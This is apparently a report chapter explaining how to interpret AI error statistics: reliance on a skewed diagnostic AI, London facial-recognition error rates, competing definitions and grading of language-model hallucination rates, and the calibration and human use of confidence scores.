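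To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model, so both models were right half the time in the experiment. They then calculated Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios.

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 0.58 | 0.75 |

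With the unbalanced model, participants mostly kept their own answers and so missed a lot of good advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the advice was one-sided and stopped listening. But participants did not resist the model selectively. The lower row also means that they gave up a correct answer 25% of the time when the model was wrong, about twice as often as they gave up a wrong answer when it was right.

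The other half of the analysis concerns which diseases people chose. According to the paper, the unbalanced model doubled the odds of choosing dengue after advice. That figure, an odds ratio of 2.00, compares the effects of the two models' advice. Advice from the balanced model multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79. Advice from the unbalanced one multiplied them by twice as much, 1.58, so it raised the odds by nearly 60%. The published odds ratios also make it possible to work out roughly how often participants chose each disease:

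| | Cold | Influenza | Dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model, before advice | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Balanced model, after advice | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Unbalanced model, before advice | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Unbalanced model, after advice | 31% | 35% | 34% |

Von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants did not neglect the base rate of dengue before they saw advice, because they chose it less often than a cold. That seems generous, since participants still diagnosed dengue in about a quarter of the patients, even though they had just read that it was extremely rare in Europe and the symptoms fit a cold equally well.

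Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice for each patient, also shifted during the experiment. They gradually chose dengue less often with the balanced model and more often with the unbalanced one. The difference between the two trends was statistically clear, with an odds ratio of 1.23, but the paper does not state the unit of time for that ratio, so the size of the shift over 60 patients is unknown. Nobody told participants which diagnoses were right, so after the instructions, the AI was their only source of information about how common dengue was.

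The reliance ratios may not measure good judgment here. A participant who took the instructions seriously and never diagnosed dengue would score zero on the first ratio, because they would refuse to switch when the unbalanced model correctly advised dengue. They would score close to 1 on the second, because they would keep a correct answer when the model wrongly advised dengue for a patient with a cold. A careful user of base rates would therefore look like someone who relies too little on AI, and the actual averages of 0.12 and 0.75 lean in that direction.

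This happened because the instructions described dengue as very rare, but it was common among the cases the researchers scored. The study's two measures therefore conflict. A participant who switched from a cold to dengue on correct advice earned credit for appropriate reliance but also added to the evidence of base-rate neglect. The drift is better evidence of harm than the ratios, because it shows that a skewed model changed the judgments people made before seeing its advice. To test whether people rely on such a model sensibly, researchers would need patients who have dengue about as often as the instructions say.

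### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts, and alerts officers to possible matches. Almost nobody who walks past is on the list. This rarity led to a public argument in 2019, in which the error rate of one set of London trials appeared to be either 0.1% or 81%.

Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials between June 2018 and February 2019 and reported the higher figure in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. The system produced 42 alerts that officers could act on. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible after comparing the pictures, and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people and checked their identities. Eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

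Eight correct alerts out of 42 is 19%, so newspapers reported that the system was 81% inaccurate. The evidence doesn't establish that figure, because nobody checked 20 of the 42 alerts. The share that was wrong could in principle lie anywhere between 33% and 81%. Of the 20 unchecked alerts, the 16 that were dismissed were probably wrong, since some showed obvious mismatches of age or sex. If all 16 were wrong, the range narrows to between 71% and 81%. The headline was therefore close to the truth, though Fussey and Murray said only that eight matches were verifiably correct.

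The police preferred to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported the result as 0.1%, and the force's senior technologist gave the same rate, one face in 1,000, according to the news site DIGIT. Fussey and Murray's report does not give the number of faces, but 34 false alerts at that rate would mean about 34,000 people. They also mention a method from trials in South Wales, which counts an alert as false if the officer at the screen rejects it. That makes at least four rates for the same trials:

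| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among faces scanned | Police figure | 0.1% |
| Alerts that officers rejected on screen | 16 / 42 | 38% |
| Wrong matches among people stopped and checked | 14 / 22 | 64% |
| Alerts not confirmed as correct | 34 / 42 | 81% |

The 0.1% is in effect a false positive rate, because nearly every face scanned belongs to someone who is not on the list. The 81% is roughly the share of alerts that are wrong, or one minus the predictive value. A commuter who wonders how likely the cameras are to flag them by mistake needs the rate per face. An officer deciding how to approach someone the system has just flagged needs to know what share of alerts are right, and would be badly misled if they took 0.1% as the chance that this alert is wrong.

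The campaign group Big Brother Watch illustrates the gap with an operation at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. False alerts occurred for 0.08% of faces but made up 87.5% of all alerts.

Laboratory figures lead to the same conclusion. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national institute for measurement, tested the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police used. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* gives the main results: at the recommended kind of setting, the system recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly matched 0.017% of the others, or one in about 6,000. Put into the formula, these imply:

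| People on the watchlist among passers-by | Predictive value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

If fewer than about one passer-by in 5,200 was on the list, most of the flags raised by a system with a specificity of 99.983% would still be wrong.

The latest official figures are much better. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. The operations led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. The South West Londoner, a local news site, used deployment records to find that the share of wrong alerts had fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is shaky, since 87.5% is exactly seven alerts out of eight, the result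 at Oxford Circus. A later Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year, also from more than three million faces.

Most of the improvement must come from the false positive rate, which fell about 300-fold from 0.1% in the early trials. The base rate changed much less, from about one in 4,000 (eight correct alerts among some 34,000 people) to about one in 3,000 (962 arrests among three million). So the critics of 2019 were right about the system they saw, but the 81% figure doesn't describe the system London uses now.

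The new figures leave out the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for British forces, says the only way to measure this is to put known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist and send them past the cameras. It also warns against pushing the recognition rate too high, because false alerts may rise too. Conversely, a force could achieve a very low false alert rate by missing most of the people it was looking for.

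The ten false alerts are also hard to interpret without a base rate. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people were black, and the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Judging either the figure or the reply requires knowing what share of the people scanned were black. If half were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time. If a fifth were black, under the same assumption, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

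A 2026 trial at London railway stations shows why a false alert rate is hard to interpret on its own. By June the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One in 330,000 is 0.0003%, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police had called exceptionally low, yet the only alert was wrong. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of arrests per face scanned, the railway cameras would have led to about 100 arrests by then. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist was passing through those stations, or the cameras were missing them.

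Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the system had scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with a single false match and no arrests directly from the system. The trial had cost £320,000. Before paying for it, an overseer could have estimated how many people the cameras would find by multiplying the number of people on the watchlist likely to use those stations by the system's sensitivity.

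## Hallucination rates: what is counted and what readers infer

Hallucination rates for language models, like the error rates in the London facial recognition trials, depend on what people divide the errors by. Developers also differ in what they count as an error, and they usually have another AI system do the counting.

### One name for several measures

Most published rates are one of these four fractions:

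| Counted as hallucinations | Divided by |
|---|---|
| False claims | All claims in the model's responses |
| Responses with at least one false claim | All responses |
| Wrong answers | All questions that the model did not answer correctly |
| Claims or summaries that depart from a source document | All claims or summaries checked |

OpenAI uses the first two in its system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another language model with web access check the responses for factual errors. It then calculated the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error. The news site Aigazine gives the results for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses.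 A law firm that took 0.8% for the chance of a serious error in a memo would underestimate that chance by a factor of about seven.

The third fraction comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Models must answer without search tools or documents (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, leaving out correct answers.

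The fourth compares a text with its source instead of with the facts. If a hospital letter gives the wrong dose and an AI summary repeats it, the summary counts as faithful. If the summary adds a correct dose that the letter leaves out, the addition counts as a hallucination. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that includes this kind of check, and it gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

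Even the same kind of rate can vary widely for one model. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* put the rate for GPT-5 Thinking at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. On three public tests of long answers, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* put the rate between 0.7% and 1.0%. By December, according to Aigazine, OpenAI reported 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses for GPT-5 Thinking. The claim rate had fallen to about a quarter of the August production figure, while the response rate had risen by about half. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, so the model may have changed as well as the test.

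### From claims to responses

If errors were independent of each other, one formula would connect the first two measures. Suppose each claim has a chance p of being false and a response contains n claims. The chance that one claim is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n, so:

Share of responses with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of claims are false, errors are independent, and each response contains 20 claims, 18% of responses will contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.99^20). With 50 claims per response, the figure is 39%. A long report is therefore more likely to contain an error than a short one, even if the model is equally reliable in every sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims.

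Errors cluster in some responses. A model that confuses two companies with similar names will get the founder, headquarters and revenue all wrong. A model that invents a court case will usually invent the ruling too. Responses about harder subjects also contain more than their share of mistakes.

When false claims cluster, fewer responses are affected. If 1% of claims are false and each response contains 20 claims, there are 20 false claims in every 100 responses. These affect 20% of responses if each falls in a different one, but only 4% if they come in groups of five, and each affected response then contains five errors. An overseer who finds one false claim in a response therefore has good reason to check the rest of it closely.

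OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5 fit this pattern. The company also published the average number of correct claims per response, so readers can calculate how many responses would contain an error if errors were independent. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, which at a 4.5% error rate means about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.955^7.5).

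| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (main version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |

Clustering explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. OpenAI counted only major errors at the response level, and variation in response length also lowers the share of responses affected. GPT-5 Thinking made about 34 false claims per 100 responses. If all of them had been major, they would have been concentrated in fewer than five responses, about seven in each, and those responses would have been almost entirely false. Many of the errors were probably minor.

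### Models that decline to answer

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline, and hallucination rates differ in how they treat the choice. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |

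Model A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model B, so it is the better choice for almost any purpose. Yet its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is nearly three times as high. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the right one. This is useful to know, but it is not the chance that a given answer is wrong. To find that chance, an overseer would divide wrong answers by answers given, which gives 9 out of 99 for Model A and 20 out of 60 for Model B.

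A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, just as a fraud detector that never flags anything can be 99% accurate. On Artificial Analysis' current list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. The name LFM3-1.7B indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the model presumably gets its low rate by declining many questions.

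Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same test on accuracy, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is also the highest, at 67, so it must have answered about 12% of questions wrong. Those are 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64, the third-best on the list, which limits its accuracy to about 65%. It answers less than 4% of all questions wrong. A public helpline, where callers will act on what they hear, might reasonably prefer Carbon, while a researcher who checks every answer anyway would get more correct answers from Fable 5.2.

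Readers can convert this kind of rate into a share of all questions by multiplying it by one minus the accuracy. The conversion matters most when a new version comes out. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% and right answers rose by the same amount, although the nine-point increase in the hallucination rate looks like a serious decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher overall on this test than its predecessor, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

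Ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a refusal scores the same as an error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that this makes models that guess look better than careful ones. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One declined to answer 52% of them and the other declined 1%.

OpenAI's hallucination rate for SimpleQA appears to use yet another denominator. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives one version of GPT-5 an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%. These add up to 95%, so the hallucination rate is apparently a share of all questions, with the model declining the other 5%. By Artificial Analysis' definition, the rate for the same answers would be 91%.

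The simplest remedy is to publish all the counts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% of a hard question set right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. A buyer can calculate from these three numbers that the model was wrong on 27% of all questions, 31% of those it answered and 68% of those it didn't get right.

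### Errors in the grading

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use a language model as the grader. OpenAI acknowledges that these graders may make errors too. A grader is a classifier, like the insurer's fraud detector, and when false claims are as rare as fraud, its false alarms can outnumber the false claims it catches.

Suppose a grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and checks 1,000 claims of which 20 are false. It flags 16 of the false claims and also 49 of the 980 true ones. The published hallucination rate is then 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. With the same grader, other models would get these results:

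| True rate | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 5.75% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20.0% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 42.5% |

With this grader, the reported error rate is too high for models that are wrong less than 20% of the time and too low for worse ones. The grader also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer halved its model's error rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only about an eighth.

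Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can correct the reported rate. If r is the reported rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the true rate is (r − f) / (s − f). Here that is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. But a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the grader's false positive rate were really 6%, a reported 6.5% would mean a true rate of only 0.7%.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that the error rates of real graders also change from one kind of text to another. They tested five automatic checkers on whether a document supported a claim, using claims that people had already judged. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller model called Bespoke-7B, scored 76.2% and 77.4%, where the score is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Yet on 5 of the 14 sets of claims, the two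 agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On one set, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B's figures were nearly the reverse.

Such differences greatly change the published rate. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points, while another checker with the same average score overestimated it by 11.2 points. For whole summaries, the errors grew to 18.3 points too low and 21.2 points too high, so a buyer could see two rates almost 40 points apart for the same summaries.

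Comparisons between models were more reliable than the rates themselves. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke-7B 20%, either finding a difference where the human judgments showed none or missing a real one. None of the five checkers reversed a clear difference. But they were biased toward the source's wording. They tended to reject accurate paraphrases, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of the source's wording. A model that writes in its own words may therefore look less truthful than one that copies the source but changes a crucial detail.

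These checkers date from 2024, and current ones are probably better. Godbole and Jia advise comparing a grader with human judgments on the kind of text in question before relying on it, and that advice doesn't depend on how good the best grader is.

Many medical tests of AI instead give the grader a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, and add up the points. A hospital could easily take a high score as evidence that dangerous errors are rare, although the score is not a hallucination rate. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took AI-written answers to medical questions, inserted a single error into each, and scored both versions.

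On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the unaltered answer and the version with an error. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the rubrics scored the unaltered answer higher 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, did little better than chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the fact that an error changes.

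Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that reviewers agreed on most and rubrics caught least. A rubric writer can anticipate that an answer should name the right drug, but not that it will recommend a hundred times the right dose. Errors that models make on their own may be easier or harder to catch than the inserted ones.

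These results apply to current system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress among the best models, and reports a score of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise is good evidence that Astra's answers meet more of the criteria, but weak evidence that they contain fewer dangerous doses.

Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against web searches, using 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored as ties. This method selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of pairs and marked it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the unaltered answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. Until someone checks those answers, a hallucination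 rate based on this method would be almost impossible to interpret.

### Which questions, and how many

A hallucination rate also depends on the questions asked. For Astra's system card, OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Because these conversations are unusually likely to produce mistakes, OpenAI warns against reading the results as rates for ordinary use.

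OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a different figure of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement does not explain what the benchmark measures, but it lists the benchmark among OpenAI's alignment tests. It also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. Since 12.2% is about three times 4.2%, the benchmark may count false statements about what the model can do. If so, the 4.2% figure does not measure how reliable Astra is on tax law.

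The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The rate for Astra was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about as large as Astra's 4.2% rate.

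Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 500 independent items, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 2.5% to 6%. With 5,000, the range would narrow to about 3.6% to 4.8%. OpenAI states that its scores are the best the model achieved at any level of effort, so someone using a faster setting may see more errors.

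### What readers infer

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article for readers interested in AI, misdefined the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions that it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of the total, which agrees with the net score of 13 in the same article.

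Another mistake is to read a rate per claim as a rate per response. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (Creative Collaboration, 2025) treats GPT-5's hallucination rate of 9.6% of claims as about one response in ten. The mistake made little difference here, because the published rate of responses with a major error was 11.6%. For o3, the same mistake would have given 13% instead of 22%.

Writers also treat a difficult test as a sample of everyday use. Futurism took GPT-4.5's SimpleQA result to mean that the model was lying in more than a third of all its answers. Voronoi presented Artificial Analysis' figures as what users encounter in "real-world deployments", although the test does not allow the searches that many deployed systems rely on.

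Developers' wording can encourage different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI announced that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with its predecessor, but its system card described the new model as "on par with" earlier ones "(or slightly better)". By Aigazine's figures, responses with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a drop of about a third, or three responses in every hundred.

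These examples are thin evidence about overseers. They come from journalists and other writers, and they show that the mistakes happen but not how often a doctor or procurement officer would make them. The experiments by Yin and colleagues on stated accuracy help only indirectly, because their participants saw one prediction per case and a figure with an obvious denominator. Overseers who see "hallucination rate: 0.8%" will probably take it as the chance that a response is wrong, but that is an inference. To test it directly, researchers could show some procurement officers the claim rate and others the response rate for the same model, then ask each group how many of 100 memos would contain an error.

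Reading a rate correctly is a different skill from spotting a hallucination. An official who knows that 5.8% of responses contain a major error can expect about 29 such responses in a batch of 500 and set aside time to look for them, but cannot tell from the rate which ones they are. Finding them requires the source documents and some knowledge of the subject. A lawyer who has both may recognise an invented precedent but still mistake 0.8% of claims for 0.8% of memos.

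## Confidence scores: what they measure and how people use them

Unlike a hallucination rate, a confidence score comes with each output, so it could show an official which outputs to check. This works only if the system gives higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Even then, the scores improve decisions only if the official can do something better with a low-scoring answer than accept it.

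### Where a score comes from

A classifier that sorts scans or claims usually calculates one number for each possible label, scaled so that the numbers add up to 100%. The screen shows the largest number. Nothing in the calculation ensures that this number matches how often the classifier is right, even though it looks like a probability. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, call such numbers heuristic at best.

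A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D, a developer can read off the probability of each letter. For an open question, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".

Developers can also ask a model the same question many times. If 17 of 20 answers agree, the score is 85%. This measures consistency, so a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time and score 100%.

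The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. For many commercial models this is the only way, because users cannot see the token probabilities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

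Kumaran measured how well confidence scores track correctness using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80, but stated percentages only 0.51 to 0.68. On one set of questions, more than 98% of the scores from Google's Gemma 4 were 100. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All eight models are weaker than today's best, which may do better, but an overseer who sees "90% sure" should still ask whether it is a token probability or a stated percentage.

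### Calibration and what it leaves out

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts outputs into bands by confidence and compares the average score in each band with the share of outputs that were right. Suppose the insurer's new assistant gives verdicts on 1,000 claims:

| Confidence band | Claims | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
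| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 140 | 70% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 150 | 75% | 0 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 160 | 80% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 200 | 95% | 170 | 85% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

Here n_m is the number of outputs in band m, N is the total number of outputs, conf_m is the average confidence score in the band, and acc_m is the share of those outputs that are correct. For the assistant, the formula gives 0.2 × (10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 10) = 6 percentage points.

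The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an error of 6 points could mean too much confidence, too little, or a mixture, as it does here. The result also depends on how the scores are grouped into bands. The assistant's average score is 75% and it is right on 75% of claims, so an evaluator who used one wide band would report an error of zero, even though a verdict that a handler sees scored at 95% has only an 85% chance of being right.

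Even perfect calibration doesn't make a score useful. Compare two other assistants, each right on 750 of 1,000 claims:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 75% on every claim | 95% on 500 claims, 55% on 500 |
| Right | 750 | 475 and 275 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Errors found by checking the 500 lowest-scoring claims | About 125 of 250 | 225 of 250 |

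Assistant A gives every claim the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, so a handler might as well pick claims to check at random. With Assistant B's scores, the handler can find nine in ten errors with half the checking. A developer can often fix poor calibration by relabelling the scores, for example by displaying 85% wherever the system calculates 95%. Relabelling cannot help Assistant A, because its right and wrong answers would still share one score. A buyer should therefore ask for the AUC as well as the calibration error.

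Confidence scores can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group. Suppose a claims handler sees a score of 90% on each of 1,000 claims, and the assistant is right on 900 of them. If 900 of the claims were filed online and 100 on paper, the assistant could be right on 846 of the online claims (94%) but only 54 of the paper ones (54%).

### What readers take a score to mean

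A calibrated score can still mislead someone who misunderstands what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the response that was accurate or as how well the response agreed with its sources. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview.

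Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings lead to different behaviour. Out of 100 answers with a calibrated score of 85%, about 15 will be wrong. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answers won't look for those 15, while someone who thinks 15% of every response is false will search all 100 for mistakes.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong; the wrong medical answer, for example, recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had no confidence indicator, and some had only source icons. The rest showed high or low confidence through a label, a more prominent bubble,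 a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording combined with source icons.

Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when the indicator was high and 3.62 when it was low. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicator and whether the answer was right therefore each changed the average rating by only about 0.15 points.

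Trust was slightly higher (about 0.13 standard deviations) with labels than with percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right.

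The researchers paired high and low indicators with both right and wrong answers, so the indicators carried no information about correctness. The experiment shows how strongly an indicator affects people's impressions, but it couldn't show whether an accurate one would help them spot errors. Participants also didn't have to make a decision or see a series of answers they could learn from.

### Judging confidence from the text

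When a chatbot shows no score, users have to judge its confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's judgments with the models' token probabilities. Without seeing those probabilities, 301 Americans, most without expertise in the subjects, read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

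With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The token probabilities for the same questions had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the models' calculations held information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to easier questions would expect a higher score.

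In a second experiment, the researchers made the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers of about nine words with no explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that people became more confident but no more accurate when they saw an explanation after the AI's prediction.

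Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the token probabilities, keeping only the responses in which it already did. In these cases people judged the models' reliability better, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. They usually had no better answer to give. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

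### When a score improves decisions

Suppose an assistant marks 100 claims as high confidence and gets 90 right, and marks another 100 as low confidence and gets 60 right. A handler who accepts every verdict gets 150 right. A handler who accepts only the high-confidence verdicts and judges the other claims herself gets 165 right if she is 75% accurate on them, but 140 if she is 50% accurate. Using the scores this way therefore helps only if she is more than 60% accurate on the low-confidence claims.

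*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice but did not improve their decisions, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. It also describes research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice but did not make them more accurate.

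Experts are more likely than non-specialists to benefit from confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which AI help with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than AI help without them. An overseer without the relevant expertise can still benefit if there is time to look things up. For example, a lawyer who cannot recognise an invented precedent can look up the citations with the lowest scores first.

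*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty to them did not detectably change that confidence.

### Overconfident and underconfident advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 adults from the general public to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with "high" for a right answer and "low" for a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

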